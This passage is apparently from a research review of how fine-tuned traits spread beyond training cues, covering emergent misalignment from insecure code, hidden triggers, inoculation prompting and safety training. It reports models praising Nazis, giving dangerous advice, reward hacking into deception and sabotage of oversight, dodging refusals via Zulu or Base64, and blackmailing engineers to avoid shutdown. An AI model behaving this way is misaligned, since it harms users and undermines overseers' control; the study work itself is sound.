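A label can also affect what a model believes even when it doesn't help predict the document it is attached to. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on short definitions in which a made-up name stood for a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Other training examples contained questions and answers about the made-up names. Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, which would describe xyz as a queen, for example, while definitions with the other tag never did.

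In a second round of training, the model saw new definitions under both tags, without questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new names better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it disappeared when the tags had not predicted reliability in the first round. The test questions contained no tag, so the tag must have affected what the model learned from each definition during training. The experimenters also could not determine from the network's activity on a question which tag the definition had carried, so the model was probably not looking up the tag when it answered.

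The experimenters suggest that the first round of training brought the weights to a point where learning a definition under the reliable tag also improves answers to questions about it. Measurements of the weight changes gave this idea some support, but the explanation is incomplete. When asked directly whom a made-up name stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and the experimenters could not say why.

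*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) found a stronger effect with named sources. GPT-3 was trained on two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 fictional chatbots, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, further examples without a source agreed with one of the two descriptions. When these examples agreed with TechNews for at least 75% of the 40, the model followed TechNews's descriptions of the remaining 20 chatbots between 92% and 100% of the time.

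In both experiments, some of the training data was easier to predict if the model believed one source more than the other. The experiments with warnings included no comparable data, such as questions that a model could answer correctly only by treating the flagged claims as false. Adding such questions for some flagged claims might therefore lead the model to treat other flagged claims as false too.

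Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and it made no difference to the model's belief. A model might be expected to have learned before fine-tuning to trust respected institutions more, since they are presumably right more often than anonymous web pages. But all of the documents agreed with each other, so the model never had to choose between sources, whereas GPT-3 had to choose between TechNews and BusinessNews.

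Beliefs about oven temperatures or a drug's approval spread past tags and explicit warnings as readily as harmful advice spread past its cue in the earlier experiments, even though these beliefs have little to do with a model's character. So if a value spreads widely past its cue after training without clean examples, that alone is weak evidence that the value is tied to the model's representation of itself.

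## Skills learned under one prompt format or language

A model that has learned to solve equations under a cue may fail to solve them without it for two different reasons. It may lack the skill in that setting, or it may have the skill and not use it. If the model uses the skill in a share s of its uncued answers, then

uncued accuracy = s × (accuracy when it uses the skill) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it does not).

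Suppose a model gets 80% of equations right when it works through them and 10% when it guesses. Before training, it always guessed. If it scores 10% without the cue, its leakage ratio is 0, but this shows only that it guessed every time. Low uncued performance is therefore weak evidence that a model learned nothing. When models are trained to show an ability only if the prompt contains a password, a little further training can make them show it without the password. Styles rarely raise this problem, since nobody doubts that a model writing in lower case could write in capitals.

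### Answer formats that hide a skill

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training answer was "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with one of these two words. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. Wang and colleagues call this format specialization.

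The model learned the format before the task. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the model could learn only that answers are "True" or "False". At the start of training, the shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the real data (a cosine similarity near 1). By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

This suggested teaching the format separately. The experimenters first froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a string of adjustable numbers placed before the input. They then froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. They removed the soft prompt for tasks with other formats. Ordinary fine-tuning had cut trivia accuracy from 17.6% to 0.2%. With the two-stage method, it stayed at 17.6%, and the model learned the true-or-false task as well as it had with ordinary fine-tuning.

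The method also revealed that translation skill had spread to another language pair. After two-stage training on English-to-French translation, the model, given four examples in the prompt, scored 17.8 out of 100 on English to Romanian, up from 3.9. Ordinary training on the same data lowered the score from 3.9 to 0.4, probably because the model kept writing French.

The soft prompt works much like an inoculation prompt because it already elicits the format. A random soft prompt that elicited nothing left trivia accuracy at 0.8%, as did training the soft prompt and the model together.

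### Supervised and reinforcement training

Most of the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce supplied replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. A common view since 2025 is that models memorise under supervised training and generalise under reinforcement learning.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". On test prompts that renamed them 1 to 4, the success rate rose briefly during supervised training and then fell almost to zero. When the researchers kept the renamed prompts but counted only answers that used the old words, the success rate nearly matched that on ordinary puzzles.

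The model could still solve the puzzle under the new prompt, but it gave its solution in the old vocabulary, so every answer counted as wrong. Both the skill and the style had carried over. When the experimenters named the moves with random words that changed between training examples, the model learned to follow whatever names the prompt gave.

Models trained on moves alone also did poorly on larger grids and puzzles with extra boxes. The move names had not changed, so this was a different weakness, a lack of skill. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples helped a good deal, and combining it with varied prompts let supervised training match or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that such comparisons also disagree because they differ in how long they train and whether the examples contain long reasoning, and because many measure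 how well a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

### Reasoning behind a tag

Many current models reason at length before answering when the prompt contains a "think" tag, and should answer directly when it contains a "no-think" tag. For *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80,000 maths examples, with about five reasoned answers for every four direct ones. Another copy, trained on direct answers alone, can stand in for the model before it learned to reason.

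| | MATH500 (easier) | AIME 2024 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained on direct answers only | 53.1% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy, mixed training, no-think tag | 77.4% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy, mixed training, think tag | 86.1% | 29.3% |
| Leakage ratio | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Words such as "wait", no-think tag | 64,622 | 1 |
| Words such as "wait", think tag | 105,655 | 15,217 |

The same model gives a high ratio on one test and a low one on the other. The last two rows show that it often reasoned on the easier problems despite the no-think tag but hardly reasoned at all on the harder ones, which may explain the difference. The model clearly had the skill in both cases, so the ratio reflects how often it used the skill.

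These results also complicate the clean-data account. Training on tens of thousands of direct answers under the no-think tag did not confine reasoning to the think tag. Direct answers were shorter when the two modes had trained on different questions, although the regression account favours clean examples that closely resemble the cued ones. Training order also mattered. With 20,000 examples, teaching reasoning first and the tags afterwards cut the average no-think answer on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Released models also reason in no-think mode, which *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes as a softened form of thinking.

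A model that gets better at answering directly may have learned something new, or it may have started to use its thinking mode. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, examined three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters after further training in no-think mode only. They found the direction in each original model's internal activity that separates thinking from direct answering. Pushing the original model along this direction, without any further training, produced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain on competition maths.

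The researchers also pushed trained models back to where they had started along the direction associated with the thinking mode. In nine versions that had improved, this removed 42% to 79% of the improvement. In two that had got worse and moved away from thinking, undoing the movement raised accuracy, so the intervention was not simply damaging the models. The remaining gain may not be new skill, because a single direction may not capture everything about the thinking mode.

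### Reasoning taught in one language

When all the training questions are in one language, that language is a cue. Facts transferred poorly from English to Persian, but reasoning transfers much better. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine models on logic and maths puzzles in 11 languages, with a separate run for each model and language. Correct answers earned a reward, with a bonus for reasoning in English. The table gives average gains in percentage points for four of the training languages. Each ratio divides the average gain in the ten other languages by the gain in the training language.

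| Training language | Gain in that language | Average gain in ten others | Ratio | Ratio on new kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 27.5 | 22.8 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 22.3 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 19.4 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Training in Spanish improved French results by 24.6 points, almost as much as training in French did (25.6). Swahili results improved by 32.2 points after training in Swahili but only 17.3 after training in English. The last column suggests that this extra gain came mostly from practice at particular puzzles in Swahili. On a new kind of puzzle, where all the gains were smaller, training in Swahili improved results in other languages nearly as much as in Swahili.

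The bonus made transfer easier, because a model that always reasons in English only has to understand the question in another language. When the bonus instead rewarded reasoning in the language of the question, scores in the training language were on average 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model. These models did not reliably follow the rule in new languages, where they reasoned in the training language 51% of the time and in the language of the question 35% of the time.

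Some abilities got worse. On hard maths, the already post-trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 14.1 points lower in the training language and 18.1 points lower in others. Training on English prompts alone mostly avoided such losses, but training on all 11 languages together was less effective and still led to large losses in some models. It is unclear from the scores whether the models lost the ability or stopped using it, and each setting had only one training run.

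Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, separated the skill from the language of the answer more cleanly. They translated about 7,200 correct English solutions to school maths problems, so that two copies of a model could learn the same reasoning in different languages. The questions were always in the target language. On medium-difficulty German problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.0% before training, 32.0% after training on the English solutions and 32.4% after training on the German ones. The two copies improved by about the same amount, but the English-trained copy wrote none of its reasoning in German, while the German-trained copy wrote 74.7% of it in German.

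In Korean, however, the same model scored 35.2% with English solutions, 25.6% with Korean ones and 40.8% with English solutions that kept key terms in Korean. Each test had only 125 problems, but wherever the difference was clear, fully translated solutions scored lower.

The language of the answer also affects comparisons of training methods. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths in German and tested it on school maths in ten languages. Average accuracy was 31.8% before training, 46.3% after supervised training and 71.5% after reinforcement learning. But on a second, harder test, the reinforcement-trained model never answered German questions in German.

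When Huang and colleagues added a reward for using the language of the question, average accuracy on that second test fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. It had been 30.9% before training, so about two thirds of the gain remained. The rest seems to have depended on the model being free to answer in a language it handled better. The source of the solutions also mattered. Supervised training on the reinforcement-trained model's own correct answers raised accuracy on the school maths to 66.8%, most of the way to 71.5%.

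Some of these gains may come from learning the format of the test rather than from better maths. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggests that this often explains apparent transfer between languages. A model that learns to finish its working and put the answer where the scorer looks will improve in every language at once. Results from Dobler and colleagues are consistent with this. On easy maths, their training raised the score of a small Qwen model without post-training by 52.5 points, but raised the post-trained version of the same size by only 4.2. The post-trained model started far higher and so had less room to improve, but it had also already learned how to present an answer.

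### Inoculation adapters

The soft prompt kept an unwanted format out of the model's weights, and inoculation prompting does the same for traits that a prompt can elicit. Neither works for a skill that the model doesn't have yet, because prompting for the skill doesn't reduce how much the model has to learn in training.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached and removed. They first train one adapter on data that contain only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on data that contain both the wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

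One experiment trained a model on French replies written in a cipher, which moved the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight places and so on, so "chat" became "jpjd". The wanted trait was French, with or without the cipher, and the unwanted trait was the cipher, which the model could not produce on request. Ordinary training taught the cipher slowly, and the decoded French scored close to 0 after 5,000 examples and just above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in its training data was encoded.

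The model already knew French and only had to learn to use it, but it had to learn the cipher from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that the method can hold back a new skill while an existing one comes into wider use, but not that a new wanted skill would spread as well. The final weights may also contain part of the cipher skill despite a low score, which a short round of retraining on the cipher could test.

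Two other experiments involved traits that were hard to elicit. In one, the data paired capitals with hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to write. The adapters suppressed the hate speech, but inoculation prompting did not. In the other, the model had no instruction training, so it did not reliably follow prompts. Only the adapters reduced its sycophancy, and only partly.

Riché and colleagues compared the method with two controls. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model had learned to associate them with the adapter's presence. Irrelevant sentences had a similar effect in the work on conditionalization. But users cannot restore a discarded adapter by writing a prompt. Prompts that negated the training instruction or reused its keywords often brought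 the unwanted trait back after inoculation prompting, but not after training with the simplest form of adapter.

The simplest adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also weakened the wanted ones. Versions that learned when to reduce the adapter's strength kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. Across nine experiments, the adapters did better on average than the alternatives, but the margin is uncertain.

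### Learning or elicitation

Reasoning transfers between languages more readily than facts do. Only about 17% of facts transferred from English to Persian, while the ratios for puzzles were 0.60 to 0.83. The models and training methods differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the gap is that a fact about an obscure person depends on links to that person's name, which may look quite different in another script, while a method for solving equations applies to quantities and relations, which a network can represent in much the same way in any language.

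Skills and styles are harder to rank by how far they spread, because each affects the measurement of the other. In Sokoban, the old vocabulary carried over so completely that it hid a skill that had also carried over. With the no-think tag, the skill appeared mainly when the model fell back into its habit of reasoning aloud. In both cases, the gap between cued and uncued performance was largely due to elicitation. The larger Sokoban grids are better evidence of a failure to learn, because the model did badly even though the format stayed the same.

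A fair leakage ratio for a skill therefore needs a second uncued test that removes the format obstacle, for example by accepting answers in the trained vocabulary or asking the model to reason. If the score recovers, the model already had the skill. If it doesn't, a short round of retraining can still show whether the model learned more than the tests revealed.

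## Harmful dispositions that spread across topics but often stay behind a cue

Unlike a skill, a harmful disposition requires little new ability, since almost any chatbot can already write a cruel or reckless answer. Training changes how often it does so and on which prompts. The most studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to misconduct across many topics.

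### Insecure code and the eight questions

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw (as described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. After this training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

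Most later studies use the same eight open questions, including ones where the user is bored, wants to make money quickly, has had enough of her husband, or asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. Most researchers count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment, but some use a cutoff of 50, so rates from different papers are not strictly comparable.

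According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts hinted at coding. The questions have nothing to do with code, so the 20% reflects both breadth and leakage. If the untrained model gave no misaligned answers, the leakage ratio is 20 ÷ 65, or about 0.31.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it still wrote insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned on ordinary prompts, so training on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause the effect.

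The effect appears in several models and with several kinds of training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in models from four families, the largest of which was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, while training on correct advice caused none. When a user needed money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment even by training on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

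### Misalignment behind a trigger

Tan and colleagues also trained a version with a trigger. They put a meaningless marker in 6,000 requests answered with insecure code and left it out of 6,000 requests answered with secure code. The misaligned disposition spread from code to the general questions, such as those about husbands and world government, but the model rarely showed it unless the question contained the marker.

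The format of a prompt can also act as a cue. Betley and colleagues trained a model to continue lists of numbers with ones that have sinister associations, such as 666. The model gave misaligned answers almost only when the test questions were formatted like the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues count this "evil numbers" model as an early case of conditional misalignment.

The triggered code model was also trained on clean data, which should tie a trait to its cue under the regression account. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) left out the clean data. In every training example, the user asked for a reply between a start tag and an end tag, and the reply included those tags and gave harmful advice. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions without and with the request for tags. The leakage ratios assume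 a rate of zero before training.

| Training topic | Model | Without the cue | With the cue | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen, 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0 |
| Medicine | Llama, 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 0.02 |
| Medicine | Gemma, 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 0.08 |
| Extreme sports | Qwen, 14B | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.10 |
| Extreme sports | Llama, 8B | 1.25% | 8.75% | 0.14 |
| Extreme sports | Gemma, 12B | 2.5% | 26.25% | 0.10 |
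| Finance | Qwen, 14B | 16.25% | 40.0% | 0.41 |
| Finance | Llama, 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% | 0.65 |
| Finance | Gemma, 12B | 6.25% | 32.5% | 0.19 |

Without any trigger in training, the medical data had produced misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5%, so nearly all of the medical misalignment stayed behind the tags. Adding harmless medical examples made little further difference. The result shows that some cues can contain misalignment without contrast, which is a weaker claim than Saxena's conclusion that contrast plays no part. These tags were an unusually strong cue because they appeared in the reply as well as the prompt. Every harmful answer in training began right after the opening tag, so a model that had just written that tag was in the same position. When Tan and colleagues used a meaningless marker as the system prompt for every insecure-code example, without changing the replies, the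 marker did not contain the misalignment.

Saxena attributes the greater leakage in finance to the many links between financial ideas and general knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. If that question always drew bad financial advice, it alone would account for 12.5 percentage points. The finance and sports rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which would fit a sample of only 80 answers per condition, so the smaller figures may reflect just one or two answers.

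Rewording the request for tags cut the Qwen model's misalignment from 21.8% to 10.0% or 11.2%, depending on the wording. When the cue was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", the version with "quacks" triggered misalignment at least as often as the original. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the cue's meaning, but the reworded cues also kept most of the originals' distinctive words.

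### Diluting the harmful data

When harmful examples slip into a large training dataset, they are usually mixed with harmless ones. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure and secure code and saw only mild misalignment when 75% of the examples were insecure, although 25% was enough to cause misalignment with wrong health advice. Diluting the harmful examples therefore seemed to offer some protection, but the researchers did not try to recreate the training context in these tests.

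Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data containing 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous fish recipes. With 20%, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of questions about a fishing trip, 4.3% about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% about guests for a seafood dinner. It gave none to the ordinary versions of these questions. It also did as well as GPT-4o without this training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment do badly on that test.

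GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to fish, despite the thousands of safe recipes in its training data. The model was also more misaligned on the sea-themed questions, but even with 10% poisonous recipes it gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it gave more as the share of poisonous recipes grew.

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless data that looked nothing like it, ordinary chat requests answered by GPT-4.1. Their test cue was a system prompt that asked the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. Without the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture. With it, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the examples and 25.0% when it made up 90%. GPT-4.1's rate stayed below 2.1% without the cue, but was 31.2% and 43.3% with it at the same two proportions.

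A small amount of chat data thus removed nearly all the leakage, while even a large amount did little to reduce misalignment when the cue was present. Secure code seems to have been less effective in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though it resembles the insecure code more closely. The different graders may explain some of this, but chat data would also be expected to work better because it shows the model how to answer the kind of question used in the test. Secure code only shows that code can be safe, which doesn't help the model separate code from conversation.

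The averages hide odd results on some single questions. For example, when a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment under the coding prompt did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models on each of three mixtures to check that this was not noise. They also found conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, a 685-billion-parameter model, after training it on a mixture of chat and bad security advice. Asking it to explain things "as if I'm a complete beginner" was enough to trigger the misalignment.

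### Harmless training afterwards

Another remedy is to train on harmless data after the harmful data. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Misalignment nearly disappeared on ordinary prompts but remained at 0.41% under the coding prompt, about ten times the ordinary rate. They describe this as a failure mode that standard tests would miss. But 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, far less than the 22.3% that remained when the two kinds of data were mixed. The order of training evidently mattered more than the proportion of harmless data, since the mixture had four harmless examples for every harmful one and the sequential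 training had fewer than two.

### Prompts that excuse the behaviour

The control dataset in which users request insecure code for teaching had seemed harmless, but the tests had not included the teaching cue. When Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions inside a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never without the note. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time with the note. In a repeat of the GPT-4.1 experiment, the rate was 0.2% without the note and 8.0% with it, reaching 30.4% on the question about gender roles. Training on the same insecure code without the teaching excuse led to misaligned answers 57.7% of the time on ordinary prompts. Including the excuse in training reduced misalignment on both kinds of prompt, but much more completely on prompts without the note.

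Inoculation prompts act similarly, and it can be hard to guess which prompts will bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The trained model could still give misaligned answers when the prompt was "You write secure code." Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and more often with a prompt that told the model not to worry about offending people. These prompts had no such effect on the untrained model or on one trained on secure code.

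In a stranger case, the training data mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions behind those 90 answers all ask for the same unusual reply format. Without inoculation, the trained model says its name is Hitler 31% of the time when asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, which largely prevented this in nine of ten models. But when they restored that prompt at test, the rate was close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced high rates, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90% across training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it triggered the Hitler persona.

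The wording of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether it will act as a cue. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt brought the network's internal state, just before it starts to reply, to its average over the inoculated training examples. They then ranked the prompts by this closeness and by how much of the trait they brought back. For misalignment, the rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.77 in Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of the prompts' text. For capital letters, internal similarity gave 0.90 and 0.92, while the correlations for textual similarity were slightly negative.

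The best layer for predicting misalignment was in the middle of the network, and the best for capitals was close to the output, but otherwise the value and the style behaved alike. These correlations do not establish that internal similarity causes a trait to return.

A high misalignment rate under an inoculation prompt can also be misleading. The smaller model's rate rose from 1.2% with no system prompt to 48.1% under the malicious one, but some of that increase presumably comes from following the prompt, which asks for malice. In an experiment posted to an online forum in August 2026, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice with the malicious prompt gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time when tested with that prompt. The untrained model gave them 39.7% of the time under the same prompt, so training had not raised the rate there and the leakage ratio has no useful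 value.

In another version of the same experiment, the training prompts stated irrelevant facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." The trained model's misalignment rate was 0.4% without a system prompt and 22.6% with that sentence. The untrained model's rate with the sentence was 0.2%. Other factual sentences that were not in the training data, including one about piano keys, had about the same effect, but an instruction to use complete sentences did not.

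One person did this work on one model and one dataset, and added the test of new sentences after seeing earlier results. The work included another 41 questions unrelated to medicine, on which the mosquito model gave misaligned answers 14.3% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 3.7% for the untrained model. On the eight standard questions alone, the misalignment would have seemed almost completely confined to the cue.

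### When the model writes its own training answers

Tan and colleagues think a model learns little from replies it already expects. If so, training a model on its own replies to an inoculation prompt should leave little misalignment to bring out. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with plainly wrong answers to trivia questions, such as that Mars is the 47th planet from the Sun. The system prompt told the model to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully.

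Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with a longer prompt, the figures were 18.4% and 2.1%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on its own wrong answers made little difference (16.1% and 15.1%). In a finer test, the experimenters sorted wrong answers from five models into five sets, according to the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. DeepSeek's misalignment under the cue rose from 0.2% with the most probable set to 8.7% with the fourth, then fell slightly to 7.4% with the least probable. Qwen's also rose, from 2.7% to 15.8%.

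Including written reasoning also helped, probably because it often included the explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. DeepSeek's rate under the cue fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when it was trained on another model's answers with the reasoning attached. With the reasoning removed from the same answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the fall.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

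Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Unlike poisonous recipes, it can arise without anyone adding bad examples to the data. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

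In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models using reinforcement learning close to the company's own production training. The models learned to hack rewards and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

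Nobody had planted a trigger. The safety training included clean data for conversation but little for agentic work, so the misalignment remained where that data was scarce. Chat tests alone would have shown almost no leakage, even though the misalignment still appeared in much of the work companies now use these models for.

Inoculation reduced misalignment in this setting by 75% to 90%. The models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, both of which reduced conditional misalignment in the trivia experiments. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote finished attempts to include a prompt that permitted hacking and trained on those, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests.

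### Does harmful conduct leak more?

In emergent misalignment, values spread to unusually different kinds of behavior. A model trained to write in capital letters does the same thing on a new topic, while a model trained on insecure code goes on to praise dictators. But this breadth doesn't predict how much the behavior leaks beyond the training cue. The table compares GPT models trained on insecure code, again assuming no misalignment before training. All the rates come from Dubiński and colleagues, who took the first row from the original study.

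| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue from training | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% | 0.31 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 0.02 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% | below 0.05 |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.03 |

The first two rows used different coding cues, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is far too large for that difference to explain all of it. Making a tenth of the data ordinary chat was enough to reduce substantial leakage to almost none. Some styles leaked just as little, and some leaked almost completely when the training data had no contrast. Implanted beliefs spread past tags and warnings more easily than any of the misalignment in this table. If values generally tended to spread beyond their cues,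 a little ordinary chat should not have contained this one so well.

Two experiments measured a harmful disposition and a narrower trait in the same model, with opposite results. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated with the malicious prompt still wrote insecure code without it but were no longer broadly misaligned. With the Hitler data, misalignment persisted without the system prompt more than the narrower trait of giving Hitler's name. Seven of the ten inoculated models gave the name in at most 1% of answers without the prompt, compared with nearly 100% with it. Average misalignment was 6% without the prompt and 13% with it, a ratio of about 0.46.

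The wording of the inoculation prompts may explain the difference. "Malicious" and "evil" describe a character with no reference to code, and "adopt an unexpected character" describes taking on an identity, which need not be malicious. In both cases, the trait that the prompt described stayed confined to it, while the other trait also appeared without the prompt, as happened with capitals and French. The forum experiment fits this explanation less well, since its malicious prompt confined both the bad medical advice and the misalignment, perhaps because an evil assistant is more obviously likely to give harmful advice than to leave a subtle flaw in a program.

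## Whether training for good conduct spreads less than training for bad conduct

Training a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code can lead it to praise dictators, but training it on matching examples of secure code does not make it kinder. Developers also keep finding situations that their safety training does not extend to. These findings could mean that bad conduct spreads widely from a little data, while good conduct stays limited to cases similar to those in training. If so, only harmful values, rather than values as a group, would spread more readily than styles or skills.

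The claim is mainly about breadth, but leakage also matters because safety data often shares a language, format or name that can act as a cue.

### Safety training that stayed close to its examples

In 2023, chatbots that refused a harmful request in English often answered it when it was translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Pretraining had included enough of both for the models to understand the request, but they had probably learned to refuse mostly from examples in plain English.

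*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that later arose with tools. Anthropic had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including Claude 4, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools, while in the dilemmas the model worked as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues think this difference was largely responsible for the model's misconduct. In one of the dilemmas, misconduct was also more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, so some of the model's good conduct evidently depended on the name.

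The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. They generated scenarios that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. For a second version of the data, they added a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning while the model wrote its replies, then removed the prompt before training. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

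| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, resisted with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas eventually brought misconduct in dilemmas close to zero, but it did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

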